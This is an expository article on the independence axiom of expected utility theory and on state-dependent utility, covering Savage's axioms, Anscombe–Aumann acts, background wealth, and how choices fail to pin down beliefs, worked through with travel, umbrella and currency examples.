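# The independence axiom of expected utility when outcomes depend on background states

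## What the independence axiom says

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of rational choice under uncertainty. For each option, an agent assigns every possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The agent then chooses the option with the largest total. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern foundation in the 1940s, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions behaves as if maximizing the expectation of some utility function, whether or not they do the calculation.

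The independence axiom is the main assumption in modern versions of that proof, and the one critics of the theory usually dispute. Under the axiom, someone who prefers one gamble to another will still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

### States, acts, lotteries and mixtures

Suppose a travel agency awards each customer a prize by drawing one of ten numbered tickets. A state is a full description of whatever the customer is uncertain about, here which ticket is drawn, and exactly one state is true. An outcome, or prize, is what the customer receives, as the modeller chooses to describe it, such as a trip to Paris, a trip to London, or a book of vouchers for London theatres. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state, such as "Paris on tickets 1 to 8, vouchers on tickets 9 and 10". A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes.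 If the tickets are equally likely, this act produces a lottery that gives Paris with probability 0.8 and vouchers with probability 0.2. Another act, with vouchers on tickets 1 and 2 and Paris on the rest, produces the same lottery, so a theory of lotteries does not distinguish between the two acts.

A mixture, written pA + (1−p)C, is the lottery that gives lottery A with probability p and lottery C with probability 1−p. If A and C are themselves gambles, we multiply the probabilities in A by p and those in C by 1−p. For example, if A gives an even chance of Paris and p is 0.8, A contributes a 0.4 chance of Paris to the mixture. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, treats this step as a separate assumption, the principle of compound lotteries. The calculation treats a two-stage gamble as equivalent to a one-stage gamble, and some agents may be unable or unwilling to do the same.

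### The four axioms

Write A ≻ B when the agent prefers A to B, A ~ B when it is indifferent, and A ≽ B when either holds. The standard axioms, close to the form in which Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, lists them, are these:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
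- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B. No prize is so good or so bad that the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- Independence: A ≻ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C, for every C and every p above 0.

The independence axiom has stronger and weaker versions. Given the other three axioms, half of the last condition is enough for expected utility, namely that if A ≻ B, then the mixture with A is strictly better than the mixture with B. A weaker version forbids only reversals, in which the agent prefers A to B but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A. Gustafsson shows that this version does not entail expected utility, even with the other three axioms, so an argument that reversals are irrational is not enough to establish expected utility.

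Von Neumann and Morgenstern's list of axioms did not include independence, which puzzled readers for several years. Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* explains that von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries. This makes sense only if swapping a lottery for an equally good one inside a mixture never changes the mixture's worth, which is the indifference form of the axiom. They considered the operation no more questionable than adding the masses of two bodies. Physicists have established by experiment that a body can replace another of equal mass without changing the total, but Fishburn and Wakker point out that the corresponding claim about preferences has no such backing. The first explicit statements of the axiom in print came in 1950, from the economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician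 John Nash.

### From independence to expected utility

If a finite set of outcomes has a best outcome, b, and a worst outcome, w, with b ≻ w, we can derive the utility function in four steps.

1. Among lotteries that give b with probability q and w otherwise, a larger q is always better. Two such lotteries differ only in a slice of probability that goes to b in one and to w in the other. Everything else is common to both, and independence lets the agent ignore it.
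2. Continuity, together with step 1, gives each outcome x exactly one number u(x) between 0 and 1 such that x ~ u(x)b + (1−u(x))w.
3. Now take any lottery, and let p(x) be the probability it gives to x. By independence, replacing x with its equivalent gamble between b and w leaves the worth of the whole lottery unchanged. Do this for every outcome in turn.
4. Only b and w remain, and the total probability of b is Σ p(x)u(x). By step 1 the agent prefers whichever lottery has the larger total, so U(p) = Σ p(x)u(x) represents its preferences.

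Suppose a traveller likes Paris best and the vouchers least, and is indifferent between London for certain and a 3/4 chance of Paris with a 1/4 chance of the vouchers. If u(Paris) = 1 and u(vouchers) = 0, then u(London) = 0.75. A lottery with a 0.2 chance of Paris, 0.4 of London and 0.4 of the vouchers has utility 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.5, so the traveller should be indifferent between it and a fair coin toss between Paris and the vouchers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) assigns utilities to three holiday destinations in the same way and notes that the scale is a convention. If the vouchers are assigned 1 and Paris 5, London's utility becomes 4 and no preference changes.

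The resulting function is linear in the probabilities: U(pA + (1−p)C) = pU(A) + (1−p)U(C). Conversely, linearity implies independence, because the utilities of pA + (1−p)C and pB + (1−p)C differ by p[U(A) − U(B)], which does not depend on C. Machina stresses in *Choice Under Uncertainty* that the two properties are equivalent. The function u can still curve as much as one likes in money, and a person for whom each extra dollar adds less utility than the last will turn down many favourable bets. But utility cannot curve in the probabilities, so raising the chance of Paris from 0 to 0.01, at the expense of the vouchers, has to be worth exactly as much as raising it from 0.99 to 1.

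### The probability triangle

A diagram that goes back to Marschak shows this restriction. It covers lotteries over three outcomes, x₃ ≻ x₂ ≻ x₁, and plots the probability p₁ on the horizontal axis and p₃ on the vertical. These two numbers describe any such lottery because p₂ = 1 − p₁ − p₃. The lotteries fill a right-angled triangle, and each corner is an outcome received for certain, with x₂ at the origin, x₁ at the right and x₃ at the top. Moving up shifts probability from x₂ to x₃, and moving left shifts it from x₁ to x₂, so lotteries improve toward the upper left. A mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them.

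For an expected utility maximizer, the lotteries of equal worth k satisfy

u(x₁)p₁ + u(x₂)(1 − p₁ − p₃) + u(x₃)p₃ = k,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope

dp₃/dp₁ = [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] / [u(x₃) − u(x₂)].

The slope doesn't depend on p₁ or p₃, so all the indifference lines in the triangle have the same slope, and that slope determines the agent's preferences over the whole triangle. For the traveller above, the slope is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so if one percentage point of probability moves from London to the vouchers, three more must move from London to Paris to keep the traveller indifferent. If the outcomes are sums of money, a more risk-averse agent has steeper lines.

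HET Website's *The Early Debates*, a history of the subject, explains how the same picture follows from the axiom without a utility function. If A ~ B, then any mixture of A and B must be as good as B mixed with itself, which is B. The segment from A to B is therefore a straight line of indifference. Mixing A and B with a third lottery C in the same proportion gives two new points, joined by a shorter segment parallel to AB. Independence makes these points indifferent too, so the indifference lines are parallel. Researchers can test this directly, because when parallel segments join two pairs of lotteries, the axiom requires people to order both pairs the same way. In the choices that Maurice Allais made famous, many people order the two pairs differently.

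### Samuelson's argument, and mixing as opposed to adding

The best-known argument that C should make no difference comes from Paul Samuelson. *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* (Moscati 2016) recounts that he attacked expected utility theory in 1950 but firmly supported it by 1952. The statistician Leonard Savage first won him over with a betting argument. After what Fishburn and Wakker quote as "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'", Samuelson soon found another argument that seemed stronger, and published it in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (Samuelson 1952). A coin cannot come up both heads and tails, so, as *Univariate Versus Bivariate Strong Independence* (Selden 2013) paraphrases the argument, there is no reason for the third lottery, C, to "contaminate" the choice between the first two.

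Machina explains the reasoning with a coin that lands tails with probability 1−p, in which case the agent gets C whatever it chooses. Before the toss, the agent must choose whether to get A or B if the coin lands heads. This choice matters only if the coin does land heads, and then the agent faces a plain choice between A and B, so it would be strange to choose differently than it would without the coin.

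The argument depends on a distinction that early critics of the axiom tended to miss, between mixing outcomes, so that only one occurs, and adding them together. Some economists complained that independence ruled out complementarity, the fact that some goods are worth more together, as a left shoe is with a right one. The HET Website answers with an example of two travel agencies. One offers a trip to Paris and the other a trip to London, and the customer prefers Paris. Both agencies then announce a 20 percent chance of receiving London theatre vouchers instead of the trip. The vouchers would be more useful with a trip to London, but the customer can't receive both, so the vouchers give no reason to switch to the London agency.

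The same holds for money. Let A be an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, B a sure $450 and C a sure $400. Someone who chooses B over A with no money in hand may well choose A over B with $400 already in hand, since the worst result is then $400. This is consistent with the axiom, because adding C to A changes the prizes to $1,400 or $400. An even mixture of A and C still leaves a one-in-four chance of getting nothing, because C pays only when the agent doesn't play A.

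Complementarity can return when a single prize is itself a bundle. Selden constructs an agent who receives uncertain quantities of two goods and values a lottery by multiplying the expected square root of one quantity by the expected square root of the other. This agent obeys independence when only one good varies but violates it when both do, so an observer who varied one good at a time would wrongly conclude that the axiom always held. Selden gives an example with two lotteries worth 9/8 each. Independence requires them to remain equally valuable when each is mixed half and half with a guaranteed quarter-unit of each good, but the mixtures are worth 5/8 and 49/80.

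Allais raised a different objection at a 1952 conference in Paris, where Samuelson presented the argument. Mongin reports that Allais was the only participant to press it. Samuelson reasons as if the coin had already landed, but the agent chooses earlier, when A and C are both still possible and the agent may care how they go together. I think exclusivity does settle what the agent can end up owning.

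 It leaves open whether a prize is worth the same to someone who has just missed a better one.

Two other ideas share the axiom's name. Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns choices from menus. Someone who picks Paris over London should not switch to London because Rome joins the list. An agent that ranks all lotteries from best to worst and always takes the highest available satisfies this condition, even if its ranking violates the independence axiom. Two events are probabilistically independent when the probability of both occurring is the product of their separate probabilities. The axiom does not assume this kind of independence, and the two branches of a mixture lack it because they exclude each other.

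### The sure-thing principle

Savage wanted a theory for cases in which nobody supplies the probabilities, and so stated the idea for acts. In Savage's example a businessman would buy a property if the Republican won the next election, and would also buy it if the Democrat won. He should therefore buy it without knowing who will win. The formal principle is that states in which two acts give the same outcome do not affect which act the agent prefers. Fishburn and Wakker illustrate it with a three-horse race, on which an agent might be offered bets like these:

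| Act | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $20 | $0 | $90 |
| g | $20 | $10 | $60 |
| f′ | $50 | $0 | $90 |
| g′ | $50 | $10 | $60 |

In the first column, f and g agree, and so do f′ and g′. In the other two columns, f′ matches f and g′ matches g. An agent who prefers f to g must therefore prefer f′ to g′. The shared first column corresponds to C in a mixture.

This is a form of separability, meaning that the value of what happens in one state does not depend on what would have happened in another. Economists had already studied the same mathematical condition for bundles of goods. It often fails for goods because people consume them together. Samuelson's point that only one state can occur is a reason to accept the condition for states, but it does not apply to goods.

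The sure-thing principle alone is weaker than expected utility. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with three or more events that matter to the agent and suitable continuity, the principle is equivalent to representing preferences by an additive formula, V(f) = V₁(f₁) + … + Vₙ(fₙ), where fⱼ is the outcome of act f in event j. Expected utility is the special case in which each Vⱼ is the probability of event j times a common utility function. The principle does not require the Vⱼ to have the same shape, so it also permits state-dependent utility, in which the value of a prize varies with the state.

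Fishburn and Wakker show that the sure-thing principle and the independence axiom become equivalent if the agent cares about an act only through the lottery it produces and events can be divided as finely as one likes. With n equally likely events, shuffling the prizes among them leaves the lottery unchanged, and so also the worth of the act. This is possible only if all the Vⱼ are the same function up to a constant, which gives expected utility. Savage reached the same result without starting from given probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), his further axioms yield first a subjective probability for every event, then indifference between acts that give each outcome the same probability, and finally independence for the resulting lotteries.

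Mongin shows how easily the extra assumption goes unnoticed. Suppose the first agency gives Paris on tickets 1 to 8 and vouchers on 9 and 10, and the second gives London on 1 to 8 and vouchers on 9 and 10. The acts agree on the last two tickets, so the sure-thing principle lets us ignore those tickets when comparing them. But the second agency could instead put its vouchers on tickets 1 and 2 and London on the rest. Its lottery would be the same, but the two agencies would not give the same prize on any ticket, so the principle would no longer let us ignore any tickets. Mongin objects that Samuelson and Savage both chose the convenient first arrangement. Their conclusion carries over to the second only if the agent is indifferent to which tickets bring which prizes. An agent who values a prize more in some states than in others can fully satisfy the sure-thing principle and still lack that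 indifference, and then the agent has no single preference over lotteries to which the independence axiom could apply.

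## Prizes whose worth depends on the state

Someone who values an umbrella more in rain than in sun can seem to violate the independence axiom if an observer records only the prizes and their probabilities.

### An umbrella and a pair of sunglasses

Suppose that rain and sun are equally likely on the day of a trip. To the traveller, an umbrella is worth 10 in rain and 0 in sun, sunglasses are worth 0 in rain and 8 in sun, and getting nothing is worth 0 in either state. Getting the umbrella for certain has an expected worth of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and getting the sunglasses for certain has an expected worth of ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 4, so the traveller prefers the umbrella.

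The independence axiom requires the traveller to keep this preference when we mix each prize half and half with nothing. But a travel agency could arrange a half chance of a prize in more than one way. It could toss a coin that has no connection with the weather and hand over the prize on heads, or it could hand over the prize only if the day is sunny. Once the coin matters there are four states, each with probability ¼, and a gamble's expected worth is the average of its row:

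| Gamble | Rain, heads | Rain, tails | Sun, heads | Sun, tails | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella for certain | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Sunglasses for certain | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Umbrella if heads | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Sunglasses if heads | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Umbrella if sunny | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunglasses if sunny | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

With the coin, the order stays the same, at 2.5 against 2. With the sunshine rule, it reverses, at 0 against 4, although the traveller still has a half chance of the prize and a half chance of nothing.

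A much weaker link with the weather would also reverse the order. If the agency hands over the prize with probability a when it rains and 1 − a when it is sunny, the overall chance stays at one half. The umbrella gamble is then worth 5a and the sunglasses gamble 4(1 − a), so the traveller prefers the umbrella only if a is above 4/9. The coin corresponds to a = 1/2, which is not far above 4/9.

The apparent violation arises because the prize probabilities omit the correlation between the prize and the state. "Umbrella with probability ½, otherwise nothing" is worth 2.5 if a coin toss determines the outcome, 0 if the prize comes only in sun, and 5 if it comes only in rain. An observer who records all three as the same lottery will see the traveller sometimes rank it above the matching sunglasses lottery and sometimes below.

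The violation disappears if the observer records prize-state pairs, which specify both the prize and the state in which the agent receives it. Here the state need only distinguish rain from sun. The certain umbrella gives (umbrella, rain) and (umbrella, sun) a probability of ½ each. Mixing it equally with nothing for certain produces the coin gamble, which gives ¼ to each of those pairs and ¼ to each of (nothing, rain) and (nothing, sun). The sunshine rule gives ½ to (umbrella, sun) and ½ to (nothing, rain). No mixture that includes the certain umbrella can produce this, because every such mixture gives some probability to (umbrella, rain). The axiom therefore does not require the traveller to rank the sunshine gambles in the same order as the certain prizes. If q(x, s) is the probability of receiving prize x in state s, the worth of any gamble is Σ q(x, s)u(x, s). This is linear in the probabilities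 of the pairs, so independence holds for gambles over pairs.

The traveller also never violates the sure-thing principle. Both sunshine gambles give nothing in rain, so only the sunny states should affect the choice, and the sunglasses are better in those states. If the agency gave an umbrella in rain under both gambles, the comparison would be 5 against 9, and the sunglasses would still be better. The two certain prizes differ in every state, so the principle does not settle which the traveller should prefer.

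If the agency used only coins and dice, an observer would never notice the problem, because for any gamble that is independent of the weather, the traveller behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximizer who assigns 5 to the umbrella, 4 to the sunglasses and 0 to getting nothing.

### The additive form

The traveller's preferences have the additive form of Debreu's theorem,

V(f) = Σ W_s(f(s)),

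where f(s) is the prize that act f gives in state s, and W_s(x) = p(s)u(x, s) combines the probability of the state with the worth of the prize there. If we again treat rain and sun as the only states, W is 5 for an umbrella in rain, 4 for sunglasses in sun, and 0 for everything else.

Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, state the theorem for money prizes. Besides the sure-thing principle, their version assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that more money is strictly better in every state that matters. With only two states, such as rain and sun, anyone who always prefers more money satisfies the sure-thing principle automatically. The principle then doesn't guarantee that the worth of an act is a sum over states, so the theorem needs an additional condition.

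A framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963 can handle prizes other than money, such as umbrellas and sunglasses. In this framework an act assigns a lottery to each state. The usual example is a horse race followed by a spin of a roulette wheel, where the bet on the wheel may depend on which horse won. People can disagree about the horses' chances, but everyone agrees on the wheel's. To mix two acts, we mix their lotteries separately within each state. The coin gamble, for example, gives a 50% chance of an umbrella in rain and the same chance in sun.

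Lecture notes on the framework, the University of Pittsburgh's *von Neumann & Morgenstern Expected Utility* (2018), set out what follows from completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence for these acts. We can write an act as a grid of probabilities, with a row for each state and a column for each prize. The four axioms hold exactly when some linear function of the entries represents the preferences. A linear function has one coefficient for each entry, so the worth of an act h is

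U(h) = Σ_s Σ_x v_s(x)h_s(x),

where h_s(x) is the probability of prize x in state s. The coefficients v_s(x) are the W_s(x) of the additive form. Nothing in the four axioms makes the coefficients in one row resemble those in another. The independence axiom, applied to acts, is thus fully compatible with a utility that depends on the state. The mixing operation already assumes a randomizing device unconnected with the weather, so it never turns "umbrella for certain" into "umbrella if sunny".

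### The conditions that fail

Ordinary expected utility requires a further assumption, beyond those behind the additive form, that links the states. In the Anscombe–Aumann framework this is state-independence, under which the agent ranks any two lotteries the same way in every state that matters. In an exercise in the Pittsburgh notes, an agent prefers "umbrella in rain, hat in sun" both to an umbrella whatever the weather and to a hat whatever the weather. The first preference shows that the hat is better in sun, and the second shows that the umbrella is better in rain. State-independence rules out this combination, and the traveller's preferences for the same reason. Later University of Pittsburgh notes, *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025), show that adding state-independence gives a representation with a single utility function for all states and a unique probability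 for each state, provided the agent strictly prefers some act to another.

Savage's corresponding axiom, P3, requires the agent to prefer x to y outright exactly when it prefers x to y given each event that matters, with the prizes outside the event held fixed. Our traveller violates P3 by preferring the umbrella outright but the sunglasses given sun. The outright preference is a kind of average over the states, and P3 requires the agent's preference given each state to match it. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, compares this requirement to requiring that any preference a society has be unanimous.

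Savage presented P3 and the formal sure-thing principle as two expressions of the same informal idea, the case-by-case reasoning of the businessman who would buy whichever party won. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) shows that P3 is equivalent to a dominance rule with two parts. If one act gives at least as good a prize as another in every event of some partition, the agent must like it at least as much. If its prize is also strictly better in some event that matters, the agent must strictly prefer it. This rule is compelling only if "better prize" means better in the state where the agent receives it. The traveller's outright ranking does not have that meaning, so the traveller sensibly prefers "sunglasses if sunny" even though "umbrella if sunny" gives the outright better prize in sun and the same prize in rain.

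Savage (1972) discussed a similar case in which someone preparing for a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. The person prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket on learning that the picnic would not be near water. Savage replied that owning a bathing suit is really an act, and that the consequences are experiences such as "a refreshing swim with friends", whose worth does not vary with the place. P3 holds under this description, but the theory then requires the person to rank acts that no one could carry out, such as one that results in the swim wherever the picnic is.

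Another of Savage's axioms, P4, requires that someone's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prize. The traveller breaks this axiom too. Rain and sun are equally likely, but the traveller would rather bet on rain when the prize is an umbrella, worth 5 in rain and 0 in sun, and on sun when the prize is sunglasses, worth 4 in sun and 0 in rain.

P3 and P4 can also fail separately. Baccelli shows this with a Mr. Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose that the two results are equally likely, and that x dollars are worth x to him if she lives and √x if she dies, because without her he would become more cautious. More money is always better, so P3 holds. He can stake a prize either on her death or on an event that can happen only if she lives and has a probability of one in ten. A $100 prize is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 on the unlikely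 event and 0.5 × 10 = 5 on her death. A $9 prize is worth 0.9 on the unlikely event and 1.5 on her death. He therefore prefers to stake the larger prize on the unlikely event and the smaller one on her death, which violates P4 because his choice of event depends on the size of the prize.

In another version, she has a two-thirds chance of living, and if she dies he will renounce worldly goods, so x dollars would then be worth −x to him. Receiving x dollars for sure has an expected worth of x/3, so he prefers more money overall but less money given her death, which violates P3. P4 holds because changing the prizes multiplies the difference in worth between two bets by a positive number, so his choice between them never depends on the size of the prizes.

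### Savage's theorem without P4

Wakker and Zank ask what remains of Savage's theorem when we drop P4 and keep the sure-thing principle. We could add up the W_s if there were finitely many states, but Savage's framework has infinitely many. The usual substitute for a sum is an integral weighted by probability, but without P4 we can no longer derive that probability from the agent's preferences.

Wakker and Zank begin with acts that have finitely many different prizes, for which a finite sum is enough. They then enclose every other act between finite-valued acts that pay slightly more and slightly less in each state, and let the gap shrink to zero, as in the definition of an ordinary integral. Their main theorem covers bounded acts with money prizes, and assumes that any event that matters can be split into smaller events that also matter. Preferences then satisfy completeness, transitivity,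 strict monotonicity, continuity and the sure-thing principle exactly when an additive function V represents them. For any division of the states into finitely many events, the value V(f) of an act f is the sum of the contributions from each event, and the contribution from one event does not depend on what the act pays in the others. Continuity is essential, because Wakker and Zank construct preferences that lack it and that satisfy the sure-thing principle and favour more money among finite-valued acts, but rank getting nothing above an act that pays between 1 and 2 in every state.

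An agent of this kind can also learn from evidence. If an observation has likelihood λ₁ under event A₁, λ₂ under A₂, and so on, the agent multiplies each event's contribution to an act's total by the observation's likelihood under that event, then compares acts by their new totals. If the observation rules out an event, an act's prize under that event no longer matters. This version of Bayesian updating needs only the sure-thing principle and the likelihoods, not the prior probabilities that updating normally starts from.

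Mark Machina and David Schmeidler had made the opposite change in 1992, dropping the sure-thing principle and keeping a stronger form of P4. Agents in their model have well-defined probabilities, but after they learn that an event has happened, their preferences can still depend on what they would have received otherwise. State-dependent utility and non-separable preferences are different departures from Savage's axioms. The traveller has state-dependent utility, since a prize's worth varies with the weather, but separable preferences, since the worth of sunglasses in sun doesn't depend on what the traveller would have received in rain.

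The theorem does not cover the traveller, however, because it assumes that the outcomes have the same ranking in every state, with more money always better. It does apply to cases such as health insurance, where an extra thousand dollars may be worth more or less in illness but is always welcome. *An additively separable representation in the Savage framework* (Hill, 2010) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an additive representation that require neither P3 nor P4 and allow a finite set of prizes, so the ranking of two prizes can reverse from one state to another.

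### Background wealth

Money can have a state-dependent worth even for someone whose utility depends only on total wealth. Let W be the agent's wealth from other sources, which is itself uncertain, and let the agent evaluate final wealth with an ordinary utility function u. A gamble that pays x with probability p(x), independently of W, has expected utility

Σ p(x)E[u(x + W)] = Σ p(x)v(x), where v(x) = E[u(x + W)].

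This is again expected utility, with v in place of u. The independence axiom holds for all gambles that are independent of W. An observer who did not know about the background wealth could still describe the agent's choices among these gambles accurately, but would be measuring v rather than u.

Background wealth can also affect comparisons between people. One person's u can be more risk-averse than another's without the same being true of their v. *Risk Aversion with Random Initial Wealth* (Romer, Kihlstrom and Williams, 1981) shows that the ranking is preserved if at least one of the two people does not become more risk-averse as wealth rises.

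Uncertainty about the rest of a person's wealth can strongly affect whether a small gamble is worth taking. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) considers an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, which many people refuse. If the person's other wealth is independent of the gamble and follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat thicker tails than the normal), a standard deviation of $200 is enough to make accepting the dominant choice. This means that, for any given sum, accepting makes the person at least as likely to end up with that much or more. The gamble adds little spread to wealth that already varies by hundreds of dollars, and its average gain of 50 cents shifts the whole distribution upward. The result applies to anyone who respects dominance, whether or not they maximize expected utility.

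Real investors face far larger risks than this. Mu and colleagues note that $100,000 in a stock index fund has a daily standard deviation of about $1,000. They also cite a survey of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million. In that survey, 71 percent turned down a hypothetical gamble with an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. They conclude that such people either violate dominance or judge the gamble separately from their other risks. Giving up the independence axiom would not by itself explain these refusals.

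If the gamble is correlated with W, v no longer describes the agent's choices. In state s the prize x brings total wealth to x + W(s), so its worth is u(x, s) = u(x + W(s)), which is a state-dependent utility. Suppose that utility is the square root of wealth in thousands of dollars, and that the agent will have either nothing or $16,000 from other sources, with equal probability. A gamble offers a half chance of $9,000. There are three ways to arrange it:

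- If it pays when the agent has nothing else, its expected utility is ½√9 + ½√16 = 3.5.
- If an independent coin decides, its expected utility is ¼(√0 + √9 + √16 + √25) = 3.
- If it pays when the agent already has $16,000, its expected utility is ½√0 + ½√25 = 2.5.

The agent would exchange these gambles for guaranteed payments of about $5,560, $2,780 and $810. All three gambles have the same money prizes, the same probabilities and the same average payment of $4,500. Someone who saw only the money lottery would call the agent risk-seeking in one case and highly risk-averse in another, although u never changes. This kind of correlation also distorts bets meant to reveal beliefs, so Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, add the condition that an expert's fortune be independent of the events in question.

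Health raises the same issue when money is worth more in one state than in another. Xie, Wu and Zou (2026), in *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities*, distinguish the case where the states that affect utility are independent of the agent's risks from the case where the same states determine both. They define risk aversion as preferring the average of a risk to the risk itself while a background risk remains. When everything is independent, an agent is risk-averse if, in each state, each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. When the states coincide, this condition no longer guarantees risk aversion, and a risk-averse person may refuse full insurance at a fair price.

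Suppose a person is equally likely to be healthy or ill, and will have $80,000 if healthy but $20,000 if ill. With wealth w in thousands of dollars, their utility is 2√w in health and √w in illness. Insurance is sold at a fair price. Full cover would guarantee $50,000, with an expected utility of ½(2√50 + √50), or about 10.6. Staying uninsured gives ½(2√80 + √20), or about 11.2. No amount of partial cover does better than this, so the person buys no insurance. Someone who valued money equally in both states but thought health twice as likely as illness would make the same choice at the same prices.

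## Whether choices still reveal beliefs

One of the two insurance customers values money more in health, and the other thinks health is more likely. Their valuations of any gamble differ only by a constant factor, so they rank all gambles the same way. We therefore couldn't tell them apart by their choices between payments in health and payments in illness.

We can trade probability against utility in this way for anyone whose preferences have the additive form. Suppose probabilities p_s and utilities u_s represent an agent's choices. Take any other positive numbers q_s that add up to 1, and let v_s = p_s u_s / q_s. Then for every act f,

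Σ q_s v_s(f(s)) = Σ p_s u_s(f(s)).

Even if an agent always satisfies the independence axiom, an observer who has seen all its possible choices among acts can still attribute any probabilities to it, as long as every state that matters gets a probability above zero.

Savage's theorem gives a unique probability, but only among representations in which each prize has the same utility in every state. Savage's axioms P3 and P4 don't guarantee that the agent's real utilities are state-independent in this way. Suppose Mr. Smith thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die, and every dollar would be worth exactly half as much to him if she died. He prefers more money whether she lives or dies, and his choice of which event to bet on never depends on the stake, so he satisfies P3 and P4. But he bets as if her chance of living were two thirds. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent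 Utility*, concludes that state-independent utility is an assumption that choices cannot confirm, even when they fit it perfectly.

Someone who only wants to predict further choices among the same acts can use any of the representations, since they all give the same predictions. The choice of representation matters when the belief is used for something else, such as choosing a policy. Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* gives the example of a government that wants people to stop smoking. If smokers underestimate the risk of cancer, the government should inform them, but if they know the risk and find quitting hard, it should make quitting easier.

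### Dollars and yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gave an example in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) in which the states are three possible exchange rates, at which a dollar buys 100, 125 or 150 yen. An agent values gambles by their expected dollar payoff and does not care which rate a one-dollar prize depends on. An observer who offers only dollar prizes will conclude that the agent gives each rate a probability of 1/3.

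Another observer offers the same agent only yen. The agent is indifferent between 100 yen at the first rate, 125 yen at the second and 150 yen at the third, because each is worth a dollar. If a yen had the same worth in every state, the probabilities would have to satisfy 100p₁ = 125p₂ = 150p₃, which gives the last column of this table:

| Yen per dollar | Probability from dollar bets | Dollar value of one yen | Probability from yen bets |
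|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 | 0.0100 | 0.4054 |
| 125 | 1/3 | 0.0080 | 0.3243 |
| 150 | 1/3 | 0.0067 | 0.2703 |

Neither observer will ever see the agent violate an axiom. When prizes are in dollars, the agent prefers more dollars at every exchange rate, and the size of the prize does not affect which rate the agent bets on. The same is true when prizes are in yen. State-independence fails only if the list of prizes includes both currencies. At the first rate 125 yen is worth $1.25, so the agent prefers it to a dollar, and at the third it is worth 83 cents, so the agent prefers the dollar. An observer can infer from this reversal that at least one currency changes in worth from state to state, but not whether it is the dollar, the yen or both.

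Paying people for accurate forecasts has the same problem. Under the common quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster receives a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the reported probabilities and the actual outcome. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, shows that even a risk-neutral forecaster has reason to misreport if money is worth more in some states than in others. The agent above would report one set of probabilities if paid in dollars and the other if paid in yen. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011), in *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, study the corresponding question in statistics, where the currency used to settle losses can affect how decisions rank.

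### Small worlds

Savage had come across the problem in another form. Nobody can describe every state in full detail, so a model covers what Savage called a small world, in which each state combines many finer ones. A prize in the small world is an act in the larger one, because what it leads to depends on details the model omits.

Suppose a travel agency pays its prizes in vouchers for a museum shop. Rain and sun are equally likely, and the shop will be open with probability 0.9 in rain and 0.3 in sun. A voucher is worth its face value if the shop is open and nothing otherwise. A voucher for x that pays only in rain is worth 0.5 × 0.9x = 0.45x, and one that pays only in sun is worth 0.5 × 0.3x = 0.15x. An observer who models rain, sun and vouchers, but not the shop's opening hours, will find a customer's choices consistent with expected utility and a 3/4 probability of rain.

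Savage recognised that a small world could satisfy all the axioms and still yield probabilities that disagree with those of the larger world. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argued in 1990 that this is the same as the currency problem, because in both cases two descriptions of the same preferences treat different prizes as constant. The observer above treats the worth of a voucher as constant, but the customer cares about what the voucher will buy. Sometimes it is obvious what to hold constant, but often there are several candidates, and the probability is unique only relative to the one chosen.

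Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, quotes Savage as calling it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. But the voucher problem arises inside a small world, so this restriction does not prevent it.

### Redescribing the prizes

Applying Savage's advice for the bathing suit and the picnic to Mr. Smith would turn his "$100" into "$100 to spend with his wife" or "$100 to spend as a widower". But he cannot spend money with his wife in the state where she has died, so he too would have to rank impossible acts. Mononen points out that no one can observe choices among such acts, although Savage's derivation of probabilities relies on them.

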